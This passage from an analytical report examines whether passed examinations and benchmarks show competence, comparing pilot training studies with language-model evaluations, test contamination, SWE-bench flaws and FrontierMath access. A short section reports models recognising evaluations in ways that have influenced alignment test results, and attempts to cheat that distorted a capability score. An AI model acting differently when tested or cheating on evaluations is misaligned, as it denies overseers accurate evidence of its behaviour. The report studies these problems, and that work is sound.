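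In 1986, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki named two kinds of expertise that such a test would not distinguish. *Routine experts* carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. *Adaptive experts* also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when conditions change. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work naturally varied, they had room to experiment, and the people around them valued understanding as well as results. Routine expertise is still competence, and it may be all that a certificate needs to cover for a task family in which conditions never change.

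In July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost an engine and all the hydraulic pressure that its flight controls depended on. Routine was not enough, so the crew, helped by another captain who was on board as a passenger, steered by adjusting the thrust of the remaining engines. Many of those on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, though many others died. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, treat the flight as a case of a team's resilience rather than one person's skill.

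Gawron and Jones (2002) gave 40 pilots a range of upsets. All 40 recovered from an upset due to wind shear, which Gawron and Jones took as a sign that training works, but the pilots' recovery from stalls due to ice was inadequate. Very few pilots used or even thought of uneven thrust to stop a roll caused by the ailerons or rudder. Case specificity would lead one to expect such unevenness across emergencies. The experiments on surprise show that performance can also change within a single emergency. Flying experience does not reliably prevent either problem. Hancock and colleagues found that experts consistently know more than novices and organise their knowledge better, but differ in how flexibly they use it.

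### Surprise in training and in checks

Aviation authorities changed their approach to training after several accidents in which crews responded badly to unexpected events. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The startled crew pitched the nose up steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. In 2013, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recommended varying the type and timing of events in training. In 2015, American and European authorities recommended including surprise when pilots practise recovering from upsets. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026) explains that European rules now require airlines to address startle and surprise in training on teamwork, recovery from upsets, and the competencies that accident and operational data show to be important.

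The 2018 experiment supports making practice more varied. Several other studies instead tested teaching pilots a routine for regaining their composure. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes one by Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, with 40 two-person crews. Some crews had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in stabilising the aircraft before diagnosing the fault. On a five-point scale, these crews averaged about 3.7 in each of two scenarios, while untrained crews averaged 2.67 and 2.60. A score of 3 met the standard for an American airline transport pilot's certificate.

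All of these pilots were flying for a major airline, yet the untrained crews performed, on average, below the standard required of certified pilots. Every crew eventually recovered the aircraft. The trained crews had learned distinctive callouts, so the graders could probably tell who had been trained. Gillen did not test whether the benefit lasted.

Other results are mixed. In a trial with 40 KLM pilots, a technique that began with breathing and muscle relaxation improved how they gathered information after unexpected events. Masson reports that simulator coaching added a good deal to classroom teaching. Landman compared twelve pilots who had learned a four-step checklist with twelve who had not. The checklist group planned better later in the emergency but responded worse at the start, partly because they tended to begin the checklist too soon. After an airline taught its pilots to turn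 their heads slowly from the side window to their colleague, very few did so in the simulator. Halldale's *First Look* describes a survey in which 98.8% of pilots who had used another such method in real flights found it useful, but the survey recorded only their opinions and did not compare them with pilots who had never learned it. None of these studies measured whether the training prevents accidents.

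The European requirements that Masson lists concern what pilots practise. Adding surprise to the checks themselves is harder, because a scenario surprises a pilot only once and pilots tell each other about it, so it soon loses its value, like a leaked exam question. The 2017 experiment needed an elaborate false story to surprise each pilot a single time. Standardised scenarios also let examiners judge everyone by the same criteria. If each pilot faces a different surprise, some will get an easier one.

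Varying the side, timing and weather of a familiar failure would avoid part of this difficulty. An engine failure on the left at 300 feet and one on the right during the take-off run can share most of their marking criteria, and a pilot who does not know which is coming has to recognise the failure before responding. The board would still need to try out the versions on pilots to compare their difficulty, since a failure late in the take-off run may leave much less time to decide than one in the air.

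## Whether a passed examination means the same for a language model

People infer from a passed examination that a candidate can do the work. To make the same inference about a language model, one has to accept four premises, which spell out the steps that Kane called generalization and extrapolation:

1. The items were new to the candidate.
2. The skills that the examination tests go together with skills that the work needs but the examination leaves out.
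3. Performance declines gradually as problems become less like those in the examination.
4. The candidate behaves in the examination as it does at work.

None of these holds perfectly for people, as leaked questions, case specificity and the experiments on pilots show. But boards also require a course of study and supervised work, so the examination isn't their only evidence of competence. The best-known early claim about a model was based only on the examination.

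### GPT-4 and the bar examination

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar examination, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the score as 297, which was above even Arizona's high threshold of 273.

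Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so the figure probably came from a chart of February results in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, which makes them a weak comparison group. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and at the 45th or 48th among those who passed (the paper gives both figures). The percentile is lower among those who passed because everyone who failed has been removed from the comparison. For example, if 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 30 of those 62 fail, then 32 of the 70 who pass score below GPT-4, or about 46%.

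Essays make up half of the examination and are the part most like a lawyer's work. Martínez put GPT-4's essay score at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. That figure is uncertain, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who had tested GPT-4 rejected his conclusion. But both sides could agree that GPT-4 had passed. OpenAI's reported score of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270, so the essay marks would have to be much too high to change that.

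The pass was also more meaningful than any percentile. Ackerman points out in *Abilities and skills* that licensing examinations are most precise around the pass mark, because their purpose is to identify minimum competence. They do not ordinarily show which of two candidates who passed is more expert.

### New items and near copies

A person who saw an exam paper the night before would be disqualified whatever their score, as No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* observes. A language model can see exam questions in its training data without anyone intending it, so the problem is easy to overlook. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy problems published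 before 5 September of that year but none published after 12 September. Easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so the better explanation is that GPT-4 had memorized the earlier ones. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it also supplied a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

This objection applies less to the bar examination. GPT-4 was tested on the July 2022 version, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as the one exception among the mostly public examinations that OpenAI used. They argue, however, that "memorization is a spectrum". A model has been trained on so many similar questions that it may answer a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. Bar questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on old questions could raise a model's score more than its usefulness.

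Law students also practise on old questions, though on far fewer. Martínez makes the related point that a model that has absorbed so much text effectively takes a closed-book examination with the book open. How much this matters depends on the work. Lawyers can look up the law, so recalling a rule from training data is a fair way to do that part of the job. Recall helps little with a new technology or yesterday's judgment, because nobody has written about them yet.

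### Skills the examination leaves out

Even among doctors, success on one case only weakly predicts success on another. But examiners of people can assume that candidates have many basic skills. Ackerman notes that most jobs require skills that nearly all adults have, such as understanding ordinary language. Bar examinations don't check whether a candidate can count the attachments to an email or notice that a client has asked for a summary instead of an opinion.

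The way test developers choose items makes such gaps larger. Roschelle explains in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* that developers discard items that do not separate stronger people from weaker ones. They therefore drop an item that nearly everyone gets right, even if it would separate one model from another very well. The altered riddles, for example, were fairly easy for adults, but two leading models scored far apart on them.

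GPT-4's results were uneven, which the bar examination alone would not have revealed. By OpenAI's percentiles, it improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, by 80 points on the bar examination, 40 points on the law school admission test and none on the writing section of a graduate school admission test. Martínez estimates that, among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile on the bar examination and GPT-4 at about the 62nd. That reduces the gain to about 60 points, still far more than on the writing section.

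Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, in a chapter for the OECD, conclude that a theoretical link between success on a task and a broad underlying ability "cannot be assumed for machines". They therefore prefer examinations made up of real occupational tasks, such as designing a new lid for a container. Success on such a task shows that the machine can do at least that part of the job, even if it predicts nothing else. The resulting certificate is narrower, however, because it has to list the tasks instead of naming a profession.

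### Small changes and human patterns of error

A tester who knows that performance declines gradually can make an informed guess about problems slightly beyond the test, but not if a small change can make accuracy collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a business-school test question that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell altered in ways that would not have fooled a person. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got the altered question wrong. A reader commented on their article that GPT-4 got it right every time.

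People can also fail abruptly, as most of the pilots whose practice had been predictable did when familiar faults occurred together. But the changes to a task that cause a sharp drop in performance are different for people and models. Examiners have long experience with the changes that confuse people and much less with those that confuse a model.

A sharp drop can have a cause other than a missing skill. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. In an alphabet that begins X, C, G, M, A, R, changing XCG to XCA is the same two-place move, and CGM would change to CGR. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general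 ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version also required counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a program. People must track positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

Millière and Rathkopf take this dispute as a warning against judging models by human standards without a reason, and they describe two forms of bias. *Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that failure always means the ability is missing, even when something else about the test could have caused it. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be general. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, even if it makes mistakes where a person would not.

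The bias can also enter when a study tests people and models under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at grammar in sentences nested inside other sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

The argument shows that strange-looking mistakes alone don't justify refusing a model a certificate. It is weaker when the model makes those mistakes on tasks that are part of the job. If the job involves unfamiliar orderings and the model can't run a program, its clients get wrong answers whatever the cause. Asking for extra tests isn't biased either. Examiners leave out easy skills because they can assume human candidates have them, so they need separate evidence about those skills when the candidate is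 a model.

### Recognising a test

Human candidates know when they are being examined, and most try harder than they do in everyday work. Examination boards accept this because research on practising doctors suggests that their scores still predict something about the care they give. It is less clear how well a language model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) discusses OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of two models released in November. One of the system card's main findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such signs can appear in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Their absence is weaker evidence than their presence, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

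OpenAI has also stated that this recognition has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That doesn't establish that it influences tests of skills such as drafting a contract. But competence at work also includes following instructions and reporting problems when nobody seems to be checking. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

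More realistic tests reduce the problem. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72%, and that recreating the conditions of real use sharply lowered that probability. A model's behaviour during a test can also distort its capability score. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

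### From examinations to professional work

By 2023, it was no longer remarkable for a language model to pass a written professional examination. Staneva and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3 took 1,149 professional certification examinations and answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on 39% of them. GPT-4 scored 83.4% on a written examination in neurosurgery, where human test takers averaged 73.7%.

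Medicine still uses question sets in this style. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues reported that general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of questions like those in licensing examinations. The essay *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?* objects that the study did not test the specialised tools on their intended use. One tool's terse, citation-based answers looked weak beside a readable summary but may be closer to what a clinician wants.

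OpenAI emphasises tests of longer assignments for its newest models. One of these, Agents' Last Exam, consists of multi-step professional work, despite its name. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost. The comparison with Fable is slightly uneven because Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. GPT-6.2 Astra also set new highs on scientific and legal benchmarks.

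These tests give more direct evidence of competence than an examination does, since a model that completes a legal assignment has done some legal work and not just answered questions about law. The simultaneous gains in several fields also suggest that a model's skills improve together to some extent. But a five-point lead shows only that one model scored higher than another. Certifying a model as competent requires a standard, such as the share of assignments that a competent professional would accept without correction.

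Skills that no benchmark singles out can still lag behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, and it rests partly on user feedback, which was mostly negative. If it is right, the model has a kind of gap that examiners seldom need to look for in people, because a lawyer who could do the hardest legal analysis would usually also understand the client's request.

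### Evidence that testers can get only from a model

In some ways a tester can learn more about a model than a board can learn about a doctor. Fatigue and cost limit a clinical examination to perhaps eight or sixteen cases, while a model can work through thousands. In the earlier example, where scores on any two cases had a correlation of 0.2, a reliability of 0.9 took 36 cases. If models performed much less consistently from case to case, and the correlation were only 0.02, the same formula would require 441 cases. That would be impractical for a doctor, but a model could complete them routinely. The cases must still come from the whole task family.

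A tester can also put the same question to a model many times without its remembering the previous attempt. This measures how consistent the model is, but it's no substitute for more questions. Suppose a model answers *n* questions *k* times each. The variance of its average score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

where *B* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* is the average variance between repeated answers to one question. Repetition shrinks only *W*/(*nk*).

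Martínez ran GPT-4 fifty times on the 200 multiple-choice questions of the bar examination. It averaged 75.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.7% to 76.4%, about what one would get from 10,000 different questions. If GPT-4 had answered each question the same way every time, the margin of error for 200 questions would have been about six points either way, however many times he ran it. The reported interval is right for those 200 questions, but too narrow for all the questions the examiners might have set.

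A test result for one copy of a model applies to every copy with the same instructions, tools and settings, because they all have the same chance of success on a given problem. Doctors with the same certificate, by contrast, can differ greatly. But the copies also share the same faults, so an error the test missed may occur wherever the model is used, rather than only in one doctor's practice.

A tester certifies a model together with the instructions it was given. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when Martínez only asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% when he added detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who had passed the bar examination, the first score was at the 48th percentile and the second at the 82nd. A certificate earned with the detailed instructions would not apply when a user types only the question, and it would lapse when the developer replaced the model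 with a new version.

Unlike licensing boards, testers of models can also compare the work of candidates that passed with the work of those that failed. They can give both groups the same past cases without putting a patient or client at risk.

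## Keeping test problems out of training data

A model's answers to past cases are good evidence of competence only if those cases were not in its training data. Licensing boards handle the same problem by keeping their questions secret. Keeping a test away from a language model is harder because developers train models on much of the public web and on large collections of practice problems.

### Routes from a test to a model

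Suppose a mathematics test contains this problem: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 26. The test could influence a model in at least five ways.

| Route | Example | Does a private test block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A web page reprints the item with its answer | Yes, while the test stays secret |
| Paraphrase or translation | A florist fills 12 vases with 8 roses each and sells 70 | Only if the writer started from the test |
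| Discussion of the answer | A forum post explains why the answer is 26 and not 96 | Yes, while the test stays secret |
| Training problems that resemble the test | A developer writes thousands of short two-step problems about shops | No, if the developer knows what the test is like |
| Selection by score | A developer keeps whichever version of the model scores best | No, if the developer can get scores repeatedly |

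Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that leaked items may pass from one model to another when a developer trains a new model on the output of one that was trained on the test.

Choosing the version of a model that scores highest on a test can inflate the reported score even if no test problems leaked into the training data. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 70% of all the problems the test could have included. On a test of 200 items, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about three points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 76% on average, overstating its ability by six points. The real effect is smaller because versions of one model tend to miss the same problems.

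### Searches for overlapping text

The oldest defence is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test, and delete it. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This kind of search finds a copy of the baker problem but does not find the florist problem.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the training items closest to each test item, even when the wording differed. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. By that standard, the data contained equivalents of 76% of the problems in a test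 drawn from Codeforces contests, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The team also ran several published search methods on the matching pairs, and none removed more than 6.5% of them.

A single false match among a hundred candidates is enough to count an item, so the judge's mistakes can inflate both percentages. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, 63% of items would get at least one false match. The team had a stronger model recheck the matches to reduce this risk. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest candidates were equivalents, too many for such errors to explain, but the Codeforces figure is less certain. Both percentages could also be too low, because the team searched only 1% of the text from the first stage of training.

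The term "equivalent" is also broad enough to cover standard programming exercises, such as the MBPP problem that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. A model that learned to do this from a tutorial has learned some programming, even if its score on that problem is no longer evidence about how it handles unfamiliar ones.

Developers can search more thoroughly when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for similar meaning as well as shared text. That makes about five million pairs, which is manageable, but the full training data of a large model runs to trillions of words. A search can miss even exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in Olmo 3's training data, although Olmo 3's developers had searched for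 overlaps and reported results on that test. The developers have since corrected the error.

### What fresh problems expose

A tester can look for the effects of leaks that searches miss. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to memorize 200 public science questions. It then got all of them right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model's score fell to 74%, and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

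The fresh questions may have been somewhat harder, because the small model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones before it memorized anything. Subtracting that gap of about 10 points from the later gap of 26 leaves about 16 points that came from memory. With only 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini's seven-point lead could be due to chance, but the small model's drop from 100% on the public questions to 74% on the fresh ones is too large for that.

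Fresh questions take work to write, so some researchers try to suppress memorized answers while a model takes a leaked test. They consider the method successful if the model's average score then matches that of a model that never saw the test. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averages can match by accident. If the method leaves the chance of a correct answer 20 points too high on half the questions and pushes it 20 points too low on the other half, the errors cancel out in the average.

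In Apartsin and Aperstein's experiment, training on the public questions also raised the small model's score on fresh ones from 53% to 74%. Spiesberger and colleagues found that this side effect can hide a leak. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of 125 of the 250 items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on those items and to about 87% on the 125 unseen ones, so a tester comparing the two halves would have found almost no gap.

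Accuracy on a different test about detective stories stayed at about 28%. This suggests the model had learned to do MuSR and little else, but the evidence is weak because guessing would give about 24%.

The team also tried a smaller amount of rewritten MuSR items, mixing them into ordinary training data as 5% of 10,000 examples. Three models each scored 10 or 11 points higher on the unseen half than after the same training without the rewritten items. The team based the 5% on the rate of equivalents they had found for MBPP. Their search found no equivalents of MuSR items, so the experiment estimates what such a leak would do, not how much it has raised real MuSR scores.

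### Training on the test task

Practice on a test's format can raise a model's score even if the model never sees an item or a paraphrase of one. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task*. They don't regard it as cheating, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of practice.

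They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models generally do better when their developers use more computation to train them, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing and *ε* is random error. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log *C* exceeds *c* and rises with slope *α* after that. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of the newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

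The researchers then trained every model on the same kinds of problems before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newer models had probably already been trained on similar problems.

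Leaked MMLU items might also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models did no better than older ones when scored this way, but they did better when the researchers presented the same questions with a list of options, as in MMLU. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats, so the advantage probably came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

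The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model can learn more than a format from 600,000 mathematics problems. If it has learned school mathematics from them, a certificate for school mathematics could fairly count the gain, but the gain is much weaker evidence of reasoning in general.

Keeping test problems secret does little to stop developers from training models on the same kind of task, since a test's format is usually public. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models equal practice on the task before comparing them, but testers can do this only with models that outsiders can train.

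### Newly written replicas

Researchers can check an old public test for leaks by writing a similar test that is equally hard. A model that relied on leaked items should do worse on the new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. A later experiment, GSM-Symbolic, altered existing GSM8K problems instead.

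To make GSM1k, human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 of those passed a further review. Large numbers make problems harder for models, so the team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K as closely as possible, which left 1,205 problems.

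Two tests with people suggested that the new problems closely matched the old ones. When people tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones.

The worst-affected models of 2024 scored about 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. The affected models still had real skill. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but solved more than half of the new problems.

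Memorized items explain only part of these drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the worst-affected models gave the wording a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or selected models by their GSM8K scores. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped.

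The leading models' steady scores don't prove that their training data was clean, because a model may have seen the old problems and also be able to solve new ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A drop does not prove leakage either. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks by repeating the original steps for collecting and labelling pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

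Accuracy dropped slightly less for the better and generally newer models, and the order of the models hardly changed. If the drop had come from researchers tuning and selecting models by their scores on the same test images for almost a decade, it should have been largest for the newest models, which came after the most tuning. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 80% would fall to about 69%, and one at 60% to about 46%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

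Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the replica controlled for difficulty, which was measured by the share of people who agreed that an image fitted its label. When only a few people judge each image, some unclear images score high by chance, and a pool with more unclear images will supply more such images. After Engstrom and colleagues measured again and corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

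A replica is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much leakage has inflated a score. A ranking is enough for someone choosing between models. But certification depends on whether a score meets a standard, and if the replica is a few points too hard, a model that should pass could fail.

### SWE-bench Verified

Coding tests are especially prone to leaks because many of their problems come from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

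One reason was that many of the problems were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it left out. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

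The other reason was that test problems had leaked into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5, which knew the solutions, question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and checked that GPT-5 had not given the solutions away. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its solution. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the original code changes word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a solution.

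The faulty problems helped reveal the leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail found in the public release notes. A skilled programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed. OpenAI's evidence shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points each gained as a result.

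OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same kind of questioning had turned up fewer and milder leaks. It has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so part of the rise reflects something other than skill. Leakage is not necessarily the cause, since some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes.

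### Newly published problems and newly published text

Some tests use only new problems to avoid old leaks. GPT-4's sudden failure on newer Codeforces problems showed how informative a problem's date can be, but a new problem may still be equivalent to an old one. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents in Olmo 3's data more often for easier Codeforces problems, so a new set of easy problems offers less protection than its date suggests. Al-Lawati and colleagues also point out that constantly replacing problems is laborious and makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. Each new batch can also leak once it is public.

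*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts newly published text instead of using test questions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a document. If the piece that actually follows had probability *p*, encoding it takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a piece with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. The *compression rate* is the total number of bits divided by the ordinary size of the document, and lower is better. An English text of 1,000 characters normally takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that needs 480 bits for it has a rate of 6%.

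Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 texts from July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. Among the models they highlight, the best average rate was 6.00%, and a much smaller model had a rate of 8.62%. No answer key can leak, and a model cannot have memorized a text written after its training. But new text can repeat old text, and Tan and colleagues accept that a recent date does not guarantee a clean test.

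The main difficulty is extrapolating from text prediction to practical tasks. Models that predict technical text well also tend to score well on MMLU, but a company that wants a model to fix software needs evidence that it can do so. Prediction is most useful for comparing models early, before developers have trained them to follow instructions.

### Who holds the private problems

A private test can include realistic tasks and still keep its items off the web, but someone has to hold the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems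 and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors.

The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the dispute public. In reply, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this, access to the problems could still help it. A developer who can read a test knows which topics to train a model on, and one who has the answers can use them to choose between versions of a model.

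Epoch's held-out problems make it possible to look for such an advantage. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest set, with their solutions. Epoch AI, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, compared the two groups in each set:

| Set | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
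|---|---|---|
| Main set | 52% | 42% |
| Hardest set | 25% | 55% |

These results are for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out part of the hardest set, solving 10 of 20 problems there and 5 of the other 28.

There is no clear sign that access raised the scores, but the check is weak. The main set has only 53 held-out solutions, so a real advantage of ten points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems and could have worked out the answers itself. The held-out problems may also be easier than the rest. A tester could check for this by running a model from a company without access on both groups. If that model showed the same differences, access would not be the cause.

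Keeping problems secret also means that few people can check them for mistakes. Only twelve FrontierMath problems are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro came from the old version. SWE-bench Verified also had many errors even though it was public, but outsiders could inspect its problems.

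GSM1k was meant to combine the benefits of private and public test problems. Its makers kept the problems private at first but promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models scored 95%. They also held back a small extra set in case the main one leaked. To test closed models, they still had to send the questions to the model companies' servers and trust those companies not to train on them.

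## What a finite set of test problems can and cannot guarantee

How well a clean held-out test detects brittleness depends on how likely it is to include the variants that cause failure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.7% on genuine riddles and 34.6% on altered ones. If one in a hundred of the riddles people ask a model with those scores is altered, the model will get 0.99 × 97.7 + 0.01 × 34.6, or 97.1%, right. A held-out test of 100 riddles drawn from the same mix would contain one altered riddle on average, and often none. Its score would fairly estimate how often the model succeeds for these users, but would give almost no hint of the model's weakness on altered riddles.

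### What a run of passes establishes

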